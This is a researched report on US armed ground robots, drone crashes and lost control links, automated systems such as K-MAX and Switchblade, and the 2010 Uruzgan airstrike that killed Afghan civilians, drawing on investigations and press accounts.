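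Bedell's report contains the only controlled comparison among these accounts, but it was a computer simulation of an infantry company fighting in Baghdad. Units with a small scouting robot in each squad suffered 57 percent fewer casualties than units without one and killed 50 percent more of the enemy, but their operations took up to 40 percent longer. These results depend on how the programmers represented robots, soldiers and insurgents, including whether they programmed in failures such as a robot driving into a beam.

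### SWORDS, the robot with a machine gun

In the early 2000s the Army and Foster-Miller mounted a light machine gun on a TALON and called it SWORDS, for Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Detection System (official versions of the name vary). A soldier drove it and fired the gun from a control terminal, and the robot could not choose a target or open fire by itself.

In January 2005, the Los Angeles Times article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported that the Army would send 18 armed robots to Iraq that spring. Only three arrived, in June 2007, and they never fired in combat. The Army had approved 80 more, but limited funding was holding them up, according to a spokesman in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007).

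In April 2008, Kevin Fahey, who managed the Army's ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". *Popular Mechanics* concluded that the Army had pulled SWORDS off the battlefield. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) joked about a robot rebellion and "traitorous would-be droid assassins". It also stated, as though Fahey had said so, that a SWORDS had apparently tried to aim its machine gun at American soldiers.

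Nothing in Fahey's quoted remarks supports this. He said that the gun had never fired without a command and that nobody had been hurt. When Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) asked him about the withdrawal, he replied that SWORDS was still deployed. A Foster-Miller spokeswoman called the whole story an urban legend, but then listed three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006:

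- A loose wire caused one, and the company added backup wiring to every circuit.
- A broken solder joint caused another, and the company began soldering each connection twice.
- In the third, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. The motor overheated and shut down, and the robot slid back down the hill.

That list comes from the manufacturer and may be incomplete. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reports Fahey as saying that the turret had moved without a command and that "everybody lost confidence in it". Almost a decade later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that it was the chassis that moved, at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the deployment. These could be separate incidents or different memories of the same one. All the accounts agree that some SWORDS robots moved without a command,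 and none describes a shot or an injury.

The robots stayed in Iraq, but commanders put them behind sandbags in fixed positions. Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller complained that if the robot couldn't move, the Army might as well put the gun on a tripod. He also said the Army had not worked out how soldiers should use armed robots, and could not do so without enough of them to train with. Fahey feared that one serious accident could hold up armed robots for 10 or 20 years.

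Their successor, MAARS (Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System), had a symbol on the operator's screen that showed which way the gun was pointing, and a lock that stopped the gun from firing towards the operator unless the operator overrode it. The designers clearly thought this danger was real enough to guard against, though that isn't evidence that a SWORDS had ever pointed at its operator.

### The argument over arming them

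Lieutenant Colonel Lisa Shay wrote *Pandora's Box* for a Naval War College course in October 2010, when MAARS was already on sale. She urged commanders not to use armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, and gave three reasons. She was writing about remotely controlled robots, not autonomous weapons.

Shay's first concern was the law of war. Insurgents in both countries wore no uniforms and lived among civilians, so soldiers already found it hard to tell who was a lawful target. A robot's operator had only a camera and usually a microphone to judge by, and the camera showed a narrower and less detailed view than the human eye. An operator near the robot might also be under threat, and would have to watch the screen and the surroundings at once. Shay concluded that mistakes would become more likely.

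She then argued that armed robots would damage the campaign itself. Under the Army's own counterinsurgency manual, soldiers were supposed to use force precisely, protect civilians' dignity and accept more risk to win people's trust. If soldiers drove a robot into someone's home and opened fire, Afghans would conclude that Americans preferred endangering them to risking their own soldiers.

Her last reason was professional ethics. Society gives soldiers the right to inflict harm, she wrote, and in return they accept that others may harm them. She also cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only about 40 percent agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property. Shay thought it unwise to give these troops a weapon that put more distance between them and the people they shot.

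Supporters argued that the military already used armed Predators, so it could use armed ground robots too. Shay replied that a drone could reach remote places where there were no American soldiers and wait for a good moment to attack. A ground robot's operator was already within a few hundred yards of the target, and the robot made more noise than a soldier. Supporters also said robots would save soldiers' lives and reduce spending on personnel. Shay answered that the lives of Iraqi and Afghan civilians mattered at least as much, and that each robot still needed an operator.

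Don Sando, who worked on requirements for the Army's infantry and armour centre, made a more practical case to Seffers. Soldiers often have to expose themselves to give covering fire, and a robot could provide that fire instead. It could also watch a unit's flank or go out in front. This partly answers Shay's point about necessity, because a soldier who is close to a target can't always shoot at it safely.

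Shay's point about cameras is less one-sided than she made it. A soldier who bursts into a room sees more than a robot's camera does, but may have only a second to decide and good reason to be afraid, while an operator behind a wall can wait. Bedell partly credits the good results in his simulation to the robots' "ability to shoot second", but he simulated a scouting robot, so much of that benefit may not require arming the robot. The survey is the weakest part of Shay's case because it measured what troops thought and did, not whether distance made them behave worse.

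It was also unclear what an armed robot should do when someone interfered with it. Soldiers in trials soon found that they could creep up on an unattended robot and flip it over, or throw a blanket over its cameras. Bedell warned that an enemy might send children to do the same. Hurting a child to protect a machine is much harder to justify than a soldier defending himself against an attacker. Bedell suggested responses ranging from spoken warnings to electric shocks, but left the Army to decide how much force to allow.

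### Did any armed ground robot reach Afghanistan?

No public source consulted here confirms that an armed ground robot went to Afghanistan. Seffers reported in about 2011 that the military had no armed ground robots deployed anywhere. Three Army units were preparing to take the MAARS robot to Afghanistan later that year to guard bases with non-lethal weapons such as pepper spray and a dazzling laser. Army testers had not yet cleared it to fire live ammunition. It is unclear whether those units took it, but WNU Editor (2021), in *Are U.S. Special Forces Using Armed Robots?*, reposted an article stating that the military had tested MAARS for about fifteen years and never deployed it.

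The main uncertainty is whether special operations forces used armed robots in Afghanistan. According to Quinn, they tried SWORDS in 2005 but sent it back because it lacked an Army safety release. Seffers places this trial in "the war theater" without naming a country. An excerpt of the 2021 article *Are U.S. Special Forces Quietly Using Armed Robots?* cites a budget document showing that Special Operations Command had developed a small remote-controlled gun mount, apparently for a robot. The excerpt doesn't say where anyone used the mount.

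In November 2010 the Navy Department set a goal of giving every Marine infantry battalion a section of armed ground robots, as part of a robot force due by 2020, according to Thompson's *Robots in the Fight* (2012). Magnuson reported in the middle of the decade that neither the Marines nor the Army had a formal programme to buy armed ones.

The Army accepted remotely fired guns on crewed vehicles. It had deployed thousands of turrets that let a soldier inside an armoured vehicle aim and fire the machine gun on the roof. But SWORDS was supposed to drive away from its operator, around corners and into buildings, and the Army never trusted it to do that.

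## Automated flight and lost control links: the Reaper shot down in 2009, K-MAX and Switchblade

Unlike the SWORDS robots, Predators and Reapers carried their weapons far out of their operators' sight. Software did much of the flying, and all of it whenever a crew lost contact with the aircraft. This usually caused no trouble, but on September 13, 2009, an American fighter had to shoot down an American Reaper that was heading out of Afghanistan.

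### What a drone does after a lost link

A drone is connected to its crew by a command link, which carries instructions to the aircraft, and a return link, which sends back data on its movements and condition. The Washington Post's *War zones*, a 2014 investigation based on more than 50,000 pages of military records, found that most breaks in these links last only seconds. If a break lasts longer, the drone is programmed to circle until the connection returns. As a last resort, it should fly back to its launch base. Cuadra and Whitlock (2014), in *How drones are controlled*, note that if nobody regains contact, the drone will crash when it runs out of fuel.

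The Air Force calls these instructions an emergency mission. The crew loads it in advance and, if the link is lost, keeps trying to reach the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes one such attempt in July 2011, after a Predator crew's screens froze while the drone was near Jalalabad, in eastern Afghanistan. The crew went through a checklist for restoring the satellite link. Three minutes after the break they asked air traffic controllers to find the drone on radar, and nine minutes later they called the launch crew, who were only about 20 nautical miles from its last position. The launch crew tried to reach it by direct radio, but nobody found the drone.

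On July 21, 2008, pilots at a control station in New Mexico were flying three Predators over Afghanistan when a power cut turned all their screens black. When the power came back several minutes later, they found two of the drones circling as programmed and regained control of them. The third should have returned to base but never did. Investigators guessed that it had flown into bad weather, according to The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace* (2014).

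A stored routine can also be designed to end a flight. According to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009), an electrical fault cut off all communication with a Predator in Iraq in February 2009, and the aircraft then automatically shut down its engine and crashed.

### The Reaper that flew towards Tajikistan

The armed Reaper was on a combat mission when its crew lost control of it. It kept flying towards the border with Tajikistan instead of circling or returning to base. When repeated attempts to regain control failed, the Air Force sent an F-15E, a crewed fighter-bomber, from Bagram. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, which relies on a *New York Times* report about leaked Pentagon documents, says that the fighter's Sidewinder missile knocked out the drone's engine. The Reaper's operator then regained control at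 the last minute and steered it into a remote mountainside.

The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reports that the Reaper crashed at about 5:30 a.m. Kabul time, with no injuries or damage to civilian property. Air Force spokesman Frank Hartnett told Smithsonian magazine, for its article *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, that officers gave the order to shoot it down only after "exhausting all options". The magazine called the shootdown the first time a human pilot had been forced to shoot down an errant drone.

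The public accounts don't explain why the emergency mission failed to bring the Reaper back. The Air Force said it would convene a board to investigate, but it doesn't appear to have published any findings.

A complete power failure is unlikely, because the engine was running, the aircraft was holding a course, and at the end it responded to its controller's commands. The Air Force also said it had lost "positive control", which isn't necessarily the same as losing the link. If the Reaper was still receiving a signal but not carrying out commands, its software may not have registered a lost link and so may not have started the emergency mission. Wrongly programmed instructions or a computer fault that later cleared would also fit the known facts. None of the accounts contains evidence for any of these explanations.

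Crashing a drone on purpose was more common than shooting one down. The Post found six occasions between 2006 and 2012 when pilots deliberately flew drones with failing engines into mountains. In its guidelines, the military considered this safer than trying to reach an airfield and perhaps hitting someone on the way.

### When the emergency mission cannot start

Five months before the Reaper incident, on April 20, 2009, a Texas Air National Guard crew lost the return link to a Predator carrying one Hellfire missile over eastern Afghanistan. Brief interruptions were so common that crews seldom worried about them, but the pilot told investigators that after three to five minutes, "you sort of get the feeling that the plane just stopped talking to us".

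Searchers found the wreckage the next day, downwind of the drone's last reported position. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009), the cause was a catastrophic electrical failure, most likely a short circuit along the 28-volt power lines. The wreckage was too badly damaged for investigators to find exactly where the failure occurred.

An electrical failure can cut the link and also disable the emergency mission, because the radio and the computer that runs the mission both need power. General Atomics, the manufacturer, thought this had probably happened to the Predator that vanished near Jalalabad in July 2011, since that aircraft never began its emergency mission. The head of the accident board ruled out bad weather, poor maintenance and crew error, but did not settle on a cause.

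That Predator was the third in five weeks to crash near Jalalabad after losing its links and failing to fly its emergency mission. The Post counted four armed Predators that disappeared over Afghanistan between 2008 and 2011 and were still missing in 2014. After one of the disappearances, in May 2009, a sergeant suggested that someone might have hijacked the satellite signal, but investigators found no evidence of it.

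Part of the explanation is that the Predator was cheap. It had one engine, one alternator and one propeller, and the failure of any of these could bring it down. Frank Pace, a General Atomics executive, told the Post that people had expected the enemy to shoot down many Predators, "so you don't want to put all this money into a redundant system".

### The handover of November 24, 2015

The crew still had a working link when the problem that led to the crash of November 24, 2015, began. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the location only as the Central Command region, which extends well beyond Afghanistan. Aviation Safety Network (2015), a user-edited database, places the crash near Bagram.

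A New York Air National Guard crew was flying the Reaper, partly to train a pilot who had 28 hours' experience with Reapers. At about 1:15 p.m. GMT the starter-generator failed, leaving the drone on battery power. Its home launch crew was 80 minutes away, and another launch crew was 20 minutes away. The rules required the mission crew to look for a closer launch crew if the home one was more than 45 minutes away.

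The mission crew had to arrange the handover through an operations director, who was unavailable when they first called. The drone reached the second base and waited until the launch crew there took control at about 2:32 p.m., 77 minutes after the generator failed. The Reaper could almost have flown home in that time, although the report doesn't establish whether its battery would have lasted.

The new launch crew had not calibrated its control station for a Reaper. As soon as the crew took over, the propeller went into reverse thrust, which normally slows the aircraft on the ground. The drone stalled, lost its link and fell about 8,000 feet in less than a minute. The launch crew typed "take it back" in the chat room. The New York crew regained control by satellite, but all three assemblies needed for controlled flight had failed. The instructor pilot flew the Reaper into unpopulated ground.

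The launch crew wrote only then that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong". The investigators could not interview that crew, so their finding rests on the chat message, the New York crew's testimony and the aircraft's behavior. The finding is convincing because the reverse thrust began immediately after the handover. An earlier handover in Afghanistan, on October 3, 2009, also ended in a crash. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* attributes that crash to the pilots of both crews, who focused so narrowly on one thing that they missed the rest of the situation.

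### How many large drones crashed in Afghanistan

The Post identified 418 major crashes of large American military drones worldwide between September 2001 and the end of 2013. Of these, 194 were in Class A, the worst category, meaning that the accident destroyed the drone or caused at least $2 million in damage. Statista's *Crashes of U.S. military drones between 2001 and 2013, by country* (2014), which uses the Post's data, lists 67 crashes in Afghanistan. That must be the Class A figure, because *Hazard Above* (Chow, Cuadra and Whitlock, 2014) puts about one-third of the 194 there.

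The real number of major crashes in Afghanistan was higher. The military withheld the locations of the 224 less costly accidents and classified the name of the country in 18 other cases, and the records don't include the CIA's drones.

None of these sources breaks down the causes of crashes for Afghanistan alone. The Post attributed crashes worldwide to mechanical and electrical faults, bad weather, pilot error and broken links. Crews lost links around the time of more than a quarter of the worst crashes, but the broken links didn't necessarily cause all of them. In April 2009, for example, the electrical failure caused the lost link.

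Pilot error caused some crashes. One pilot crashed a Predator near Kandahar in January 2010 because she did not realise she was flying it upside down. Another had been warned about high ground, but he was hurrying to help troops and preoccupied with storm clouds, and he flew his aircraft into a 17,000-foot mountain.

The Post also published Air Force accident rates, which allow for the number of hours flown:

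| Aircraft | Period | Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | First dozen years | 13.7 |
| Predator | Since 2009 | 4.79 |
| Reaper | Five years to about 2014 | 3.17 |
| F-16 (crewed) | Five years to about 2014 | 1.96 |
| F-15 (crewed) | Five years to about 2014 | 1.47 |

The Predator's accident rate fell by about two-thirds but was still more than twice that of the F-16. But HeraldNet's *More U.S. military drones crashing than ever as new problems emerge* reports that 20 large Air Force drones suffered Class A accidents in 2015, more than in any previous year. Investigators had traced a recurring fault to the starter-generator, the part that failed on the Reaper that November.

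By mid-2014 no one had died in any of these accidents, partly through luck. On August 20, 2011, an armed Predator's propeller broke over Jalalabad, and the aircraft fell onto two housing compounds and started a fire. The military compensated the owners.

### A drone through the wing of a transport plane

Five days before the Jalalabad crash, a C-130 transport plane descending towards a base at Sharana, in eastern Afghanistan, collided with a Shadow, a 375-pound unarmed Army reconnaissance drone. The Shadow tore a hole in the left wing between two propellers, and fuel poured out. The crew shut down an engine and landed within two minutes, unhurt. An early Air Force statement described the damage as light.

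Less than a minute after the landing, the drone's operator radioed the control tower to say that he had lost track of his aircraft. The controller told him that a C-130 had hit a drone and that the drone was probably his.

Colonel Robert Sova, who oversaw drone capabilities at the Army's training command, said that the Shadow was where it was supposed to be. Air traffic control had put it in a holding pattern off the end of the runway, and the C-130 flew through that pattern, according to sUAS News (2011). Sova was defending his own service's drone, but two Pentagon officials later told the Post that the operator was not at fault. The Air Force censored the official cause, but other documents it released show that the air traffic controller, a civilian contractor, was temporarily demoted and had to retrain. This suggests that investigators at least partly blamed the controller.

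If Sova was right, the drone followed its instructions and still hit another aircraft. A pilot on board might have seen the C-130 coming, but most military drones at the time had neither radar nor an anti-collision system.

### K-MAX, the helicopter that delivered supplies

The Marines used a cargo helicopter, the K-MAX, that depended much more on automation. It could carry a pilot, but Lockheed Martin and Kaman had adapted it to fly without one. On December 17, 2011, it made its first delivery in Afghanistan, taking about 3,500 pounds of food and supplies from Camp Dwyer to Combat Outpost Payne in an hour and a half. Boling (2011), in *Unmanned helicopter makes first delivery for Marines in Afghanistan*, quotes a member of the unit as saying a convoy had been due to take the cargo. The project's main purpose was to keep trucks off the roads of Helmand province, where bombs were common.

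Once someone had entered a destination, K-MAX could fly an entire mission by itself. An operator on the ground could also take over and fly it remotely. A Marine officer commanded the mission, and Lockheed contractors at the control station supervised the flight.

By May 2013, two K-MAX helicopters had flown more than 1,000 missions and delivered 3.2 million pounds of cargo, according to The Washington Times (2013). Lockheed Martin (2014) reported a final total of more than 4.5 million pounds over nearly three years. These figures show that the automation was useful, but they don't include how often operators had to intervene.

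On the evening of June 5, 2013, a K-MAX was bringing rations to an outpost, with a 2,000-pound load in a net underneath. The crew expected a headwind of 15 miles an hour, but the helicopter met a tailwind. The load began to swing. The operators tried to turn the aircraft into the wind, but the swinging got worse and the $11.1 million helicopter crashed on the landing zone. Nobody was hurt.

A Marine spokesman at first ruled out pilot error because the helicopter was making the delivery in autonomous mode, without a pilot's input (Asian Defence News, 2013). Investigators later found that the accident was preventable and that the operators had intervened too slowly, according to *Why pilots couldn’t stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing* (Lamoth, 2014). They also faulted people near the landing zone for not sending an updated weather report or warning the operators that the helicopter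 was out of control.

The spokesman had assumed that people could not make a piloting error if they were not flying the aircraft. But the operators were there to notice trouble and step in, much like a human on the loop. They had the authority and the controls to do so, but they acted too late.

### Switchblade and the choice of target

Switchblade is a small drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it hits its target. A soldier can carry it in a backpack and launch it from a tube. According to Defense Industry Daily's *US Military Bringing a Switchblade to A Gun Fight*, the Army gave the drone's maker, AeroVironment, a contract in mid-2011 to supply it quickly to troops, and planned to have it in Afghanistan by summer 2012.

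The operator uses live video from the drone to find and confirm a target, then sends a command that arms the explosive and locks the drone's path onto that target. Software flies the drone there, but the operator can still call off the attack. Shephard Media's *AeroVironment wins $4.9m US Army contract* includes the claim that no other weapon offers this level of control. The claim is promotional and overstated, since a Predator crew could also divert a Hellfire after firing it.

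In the attack procedure that AeroVironment describes for Switchblade, a person chooses the target and the software handles the flying. Steve Gitlin, the company's marketing chief, is quoted in Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* explaining that the operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there and keeps it on the target. If the operator chooses the wrong man, good tracking makes the drone more likely to hit him. AeroVironment's datasheet, *Switchblade* (2017), says that the drone "can be operated manually or autonomously", which makes it easy to mistake for an autonomous weapon.

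The same limit applies to K-MAX and to the Predators that circled safely during the power cut. Their software used positions, heights and routes that people had entered beforehand, and it did not have to judge whether someone on the ground was a fighter. Neither the thousands of successful flights nor the crashes show whether a machine could make that judgment. None of the accounts describes a drone that chose a target or fired a weapon after losing contact with its crew.

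The crashes are more relevant to whether a person can supervise an automated weapon and stop it in time. The Reaper's crew could not stop it from flying towards Tajikistan, and the K-MAX operators reacted too late. If a civilian is near the target, a Switchblade operator has to notice, decide what to do and get a command through before the drone arrives. None of these descriptions covers what an armed Switchblade does if it loses its control link on the way.

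## The Uruzgan airstrike of February 2010

On February 21, 2010, a Predator crew at Creech followed three vehicles through the mountains of southern Afghanistan for more than three and a half hours. Two Army helicopters then destroyed the vehicles because the American commander on the ground believed they carried Taliban fighters, but everyone in them was a civilian. The strike did not start with a faulty aircraft or a lost link.

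U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The Army paid $5,000 in compensation for each of 23 deaths, but the exact number killed is still unclear. The sociologist Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, gives the military's upper figure as 16 and the figure in most early reports as 27.

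In *Kill Chain*, the journalist Cockburn describes two small SUVs and a pickup that set out soon after midnight for the country's main paved road, with more than thirty men, women and children crammed inside. Some were going to look for work in Iran, and others were students, shopkeepers or people with medical appointments. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and they travelled together for safety. A mechanic among them later said, "We were a little scared of the Taliban, but not of government forces."

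Much more is public about this strike than about most others. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) published the crew's cockpit and radio conversations, which the Los Angeles Times had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A month later the American Civil Liberties Union got the Army's investigation file of more than 2,000 pages and posted it in parts, including *Uruzgan Investigation* (ACLU, 2011). Derek Gregory, the geographer who writes Geographical Imaginations, used the whole file to write the fullest reconstruction of the strike.

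### Headlights before dawn

At about 3 a.m. helicopters landed a 12-man American special forces team, a ground controller and some 50 Afghan police and soldiers near the village of Khod. They had come to find a bomb workshop, but they were under orders not to start searching until 6:15, so they waited in the dark. They had reason to be nervous, because the team had been in 22 firefights on its previous tour in the area and a roadside bomb had killed another team's captain six months earlier. The ground controller was on his last mission before going home.

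The team's interpreter also picked up Taliban radio messages calling fighters to gather and, later, to surround the Americans, so there probably were insurgents nearby who wanted to attack. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) points out that the team could not tell where the speakers were unless a separate intelligence unit located the signal. The mistake was to assume that the insurgents were the people in the vehicles.

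At 4:54 an AC-130 gunship circling over the village found three vehicles with their headlights on, five or six kilometres away. "Those vehicles are bad," the ground controller replied. Nine minutes later he was fairly sure that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Special forces had a separate chain of command from NATO's, and their rules let them strike first against people who showed "hostile intent". Tactical manoeuvring was one sign of hostile intent, but the controller knew only that the vehicles were moving roughly towards Khod.

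The gunship's infrared camera showed the passengers only as hot spots, so its commander asked the Predator crew to look at them. At 5:09 the Predator pilot reported "definite tactical movement". He later told investigators he meant that people were not moving in the random way he would expect of "normal civilians". Gregory asks what the passengers, who were normal civilians, could have done differently to look like civilians.

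Three minutes after that report, the controller radioed that they needed "to destroy all these vehicles and all the people associated with them". The ground force commander, a special forces captain on at least his third Afghan tour, held back. Nobody had confirmed a weapon, and the vehicles were too far away to be an immediate threat. At 5:22 the controller admitted that "the current rules of engagement don't fit". The gunship ran low on fuel and left at 5:34, after which the team relied on the Predator crew alone to watch the vehicles.

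The sensor operator mostly kept the camera on the leading pickup, which had only men in the back. The women and children were in the other two vehicles, where the screeners in Florida could see them only if they got out. The crew spent longer discussing the model of the SUVs (a Suburban, a Jeep, perhaps a Ford Explorer from the early 1990s) than who was in them. Gregory suggests that they recognised the cars more easily than the people.

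The ground force commander could see neither the drone's video nor the screeners' chat messages, and the Predator crew didn't know this. His team had left its portable video receiver behind, partly because he was counting on the drone and its analysts. He learned what the camera showed only from the pilot's descriptions, which the controller repeated to him.

### Rifles, children and a prayer

Early in the flight, the pilot said, "I was hoping we could make out a rifle." When the camera showed none, he treated even that as suspicious, saying that Afghan men wrapped their weapons in their clothes so that no one could identify them.

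At 5:34 the pilot and sensor operator thought they saw a rifle, and the screeners reported a possible weapon. The investigators eventually counted three positive identifications of weapons during the whole flight, possibly all of the same weapon. The pilot first told them about some 200 sightings of long cylindrical objects, then estimated about 30 weapons, then conceded that the screeners had made only one or two definite identifications. Rifles are common in Afghanistan, and Gregory argues that so few among so many men suggested the group was not a Taliban force. According to Holder, the passengers had no weapons.

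Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts how the crew responded when the screeners reported a child near one of the SUVs at 5:36. The sensor operator said, "I don't think they have kids out at this hour." When the screeners added that the child was helping men load the vehicle, the pilot replied, "that means he's guilty." By 5:38 the screeners had reported two children. There was no qualification in the messages that an intelligence sergeant later read to investigators, but the pilot told the ground controller about "two possible children".

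The pilot said afterwards that he added "possible" whenever the crew was unsure of an identification. This was reasonable, and he reported the rifle as "possible" too. But he also complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The main screener, a civilian contractor, told investigators she had to be "100 per cent OK" with an assessment before making it. If so, her reports of children deserved more weight than the crew gave them.

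At 5:40 the screeners wrote that a man had helped a child into the back of an SUV. The crew thought they saw a scuffle at the back of the pickup, possibly the same event. The pilot radioed "potential use of human shields" without asking the screeners, though no one had any other evidence that human shields were being used.

Just after 6:15 the passengers got out to pray. Mother Jones' *What To Read This Morning* (2011) quotes the Los Angeles Times account, in which the sensor operator said, "Praying? I mean, seriously, that's what they do." The mission intelligence coordinator added, "They're gonna do something nefarious." This was the ordinary dawn prayer, which devout Muslims say whichever side they are on, so it could not show whether the passengers were fighters or travellers.

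### How a precaution became an emergency

Shortly after 5:40 the ground force commander had asked his headquarters in Kandahar for an "AirTIC". TIC stands for troops in contact, meaning soldiers exchanging fire with the enemy, and a TIC call brings aircraft within minutes. Special forces used the AirTIC, an unofficial version, to get aircraft overhead in case a fight started.

At 6:01 the helicopter base logged the request without the word "Air", as support for a TIC (troops in contact), and the crews of two OH-58 Kiowas, small armed scout helicopters, hurried to take off. Their commander radioed that he was responding to 35 to 50 Taliban with heavy weapons who were closing in on the team. The lead pilot thought the Americans were "about to get rolled". Nobody in the vehicles had fired at the Americans, and the vehicles were still miles away.

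Two F-15E jets arrived first, flying over at about 6:50. The ground force commander was furious because he wanted slow helicopters whose crews could see whom they were attacking, and he thought the jets' noise had warned the convoy. The vehicles, which had been heading south, turned west along a ridge.

The people in the convoy had looked like attackers as they approached Khod. At 7:08 the ground controller said they were trying either "to flank us" or to avoid contact, and the pilot answered that his crew couldn't tell yet. The sensor operator thought that people who wanted to get away would have gone home. The controller later agreed. When an investigator asked what the convoy could have done to prevent the attack, he said it could have "travelled north".

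This time the screeners disagreed emphatically. At 7:10 the main screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area". The intelligence coordinator answered that the vehicles might be flanking. The screener had seen them pass every road they could have used to turn towards the team, so she wrote again that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking", blue meaning the military's own side. The coordinator attributed the change of direction to the jets. The crew never told the ground controller what the screeners thought.

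The pilot defended this as "the most conservative call" because it kept "our guys on the ground safe". One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had understood a conservative call to mean not firing.

Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) quotes an exchange at 7:38 in which the children's ages came up again. The pilot passed on the screeners' count of 21 military-age males, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant "teenagers or toddlers". The sensor operator answered "adolescents or teens" without consulting the screeners, who then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller said a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, though nobody in that exchange had said the adolescent was armed.

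The ground force commander heard only one of the screeners' two main doubts, and in a weaker form. He heard first about possible children and then about a teenager who might fight. He never heard that trained analysts thought the convoy was leaving.

### Two headquarters and one decision

The video was also playing on a giant screen at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar. The captain on duty had been in the job for three weeks, and the three more senior officers were asleep. He acknowledged the team's reports but did not wake anyone. He made no log entries for two hours after 5:36.

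His replacement arrived at 7:35, saw that the vehicles were moving away from Khod, and fetched a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan saw no hostile act or intent in the video. Reports of children worried him, and he did not think a few rifles were significant, since "everybody has a weapon in this country". He recommended a show of force instead of an attack.

Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the next headquarters up, at Bagram, walked into his operations centre and asked, "Have we dropped?" His deputy defended the decision to wait. At 8:20 Benton telephoned Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, the commander in Kandahar, who had just woken up. Benton did not give a direct order, but Petit understood the message as "to put lethal fires on them". Benton believed the vehicles were closing in on Khod. He had not looked at a map and had missed an icon on the video that showed them heading southwest.

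Petit listened to Cowan and relaxed when he heard how far away the vehicles were. Another unit offered Apache helicopters that could force the convoy to stop so that soldiers could search it, and Petit's staff accepted. It was a good plan, but the ground force commander knew nothing about it.

Staff in Kandahar had measured the distance at 12.8 kilometres in a straight line. Even afterwards, the people involved gave investigators very different estimates of how long the vehicles would have taken to reach Khod.

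| Who gave the estimate | Time to reach Khod |
|---|---|
| Pilot of the second helicopter | About three hours |
| Lieutenant commanding the helicopters | At least a couple of hours |
| Officer who arranged air support in Kandahar | 35–45 minutes |
| Ground force commander | 15–20 minutes |

The vehicles would have had to average about 24 miles an hour in a straight line to cover that distance in 20 minutes. They had rarely exceeded 10 miles an hour on these mountain tracks, although they had recently sped up.

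The ground force commander's estimate is easier to understand given the other information he was receiving. At 7:44 his team intercepted another call for fighters to gather. Women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an imminent attack, and guards farther south were already exchanging fire with insurgents. Another intelligence report mentioned one group trying to link up with another. He concluded that the convoy was coming round to finish surrounding his men.

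The ground commander had the authority to order the attack himself. General McChrystal's 2009 limits on air attacks mainly concerned houses, and these vehicles were in open country. The commander insisted that he told Kandahar of his decision between 8:20 and 8:30. The day captain there insisted that they would have stopped the attack if they had been told. The investigators could not settle the point because their transcripts of the team's reports ended at 6:50.

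The Kiowas attacked at 8:46. According to a passage of Cockburn's book in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), the crews had heard about three weapons and 21 military-age men but nothing about adolescents or children. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reported that they stopped firing missiles and rockets when they saw brightly coloured clothing. The Predator crew had been preparing to chase survivors with its one remaining Hellfire, but the passengers surrendered and the crew never fired. Someone watching reported women near the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25.

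Estimates of the convoy's distance from Khod at that moment range from seven miles, in the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*, to 13 miles, in Holder's article. Either way, the convoy was much farther from Khod than when the gunship found it.

### What McHale's investigation found

The coalition's headquarters in Kabul did not learn of the civilian casualties until early evening. Within hours of a briefing on them, McChrystal ordered Army Major General Timothy McHale to investigate and gave him three pages of questions and instructions. McHale's team included five senior officers and five legal staff. They took sworn statements in Afghanistan, including from survivors in hospital, and interviewed people in the United States by telephone. They also watched the drone's video and the helicopters' gun camera footage. Their timeline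 ran 66 feet around the walls of a hangar.

The Army calls this an informal investigation. It establishes facts and does not try a named person, so McHale needed only a preponderance of the evidence for his findings. The rules also barred him from considering similar incidents. The released file has no testimony from the sensor operator, and it isn't clear whether the team failed to interview that person or the Pentagon left the pages out. The Pentagon has not released the videos, so outsiders can't check whether the screeners or the crew interpreted the footage more accurately.

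McHale's April 2010 report named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground force commander's decision to attack, and badly defined terms. He praised the commander's "tactical patience" over several hours, but found that he did not understand who was in the vehicles, where the vehicles were or which way they were going. The command posts should have given the commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. The crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional", and McHale thought the crew's wish to attack had skewed it. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* quotes the finding that the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians.

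McHale recommended banning the term "military-age male" because it implies that every adult man is a fighter, and McChrystal agreed. The Predator crew had started using it routinely at 5:34, when they thought they saw a rifle. The Army also began warning soldiers that a word like "flanking" can lead people to assume hostile intent without good grounds.

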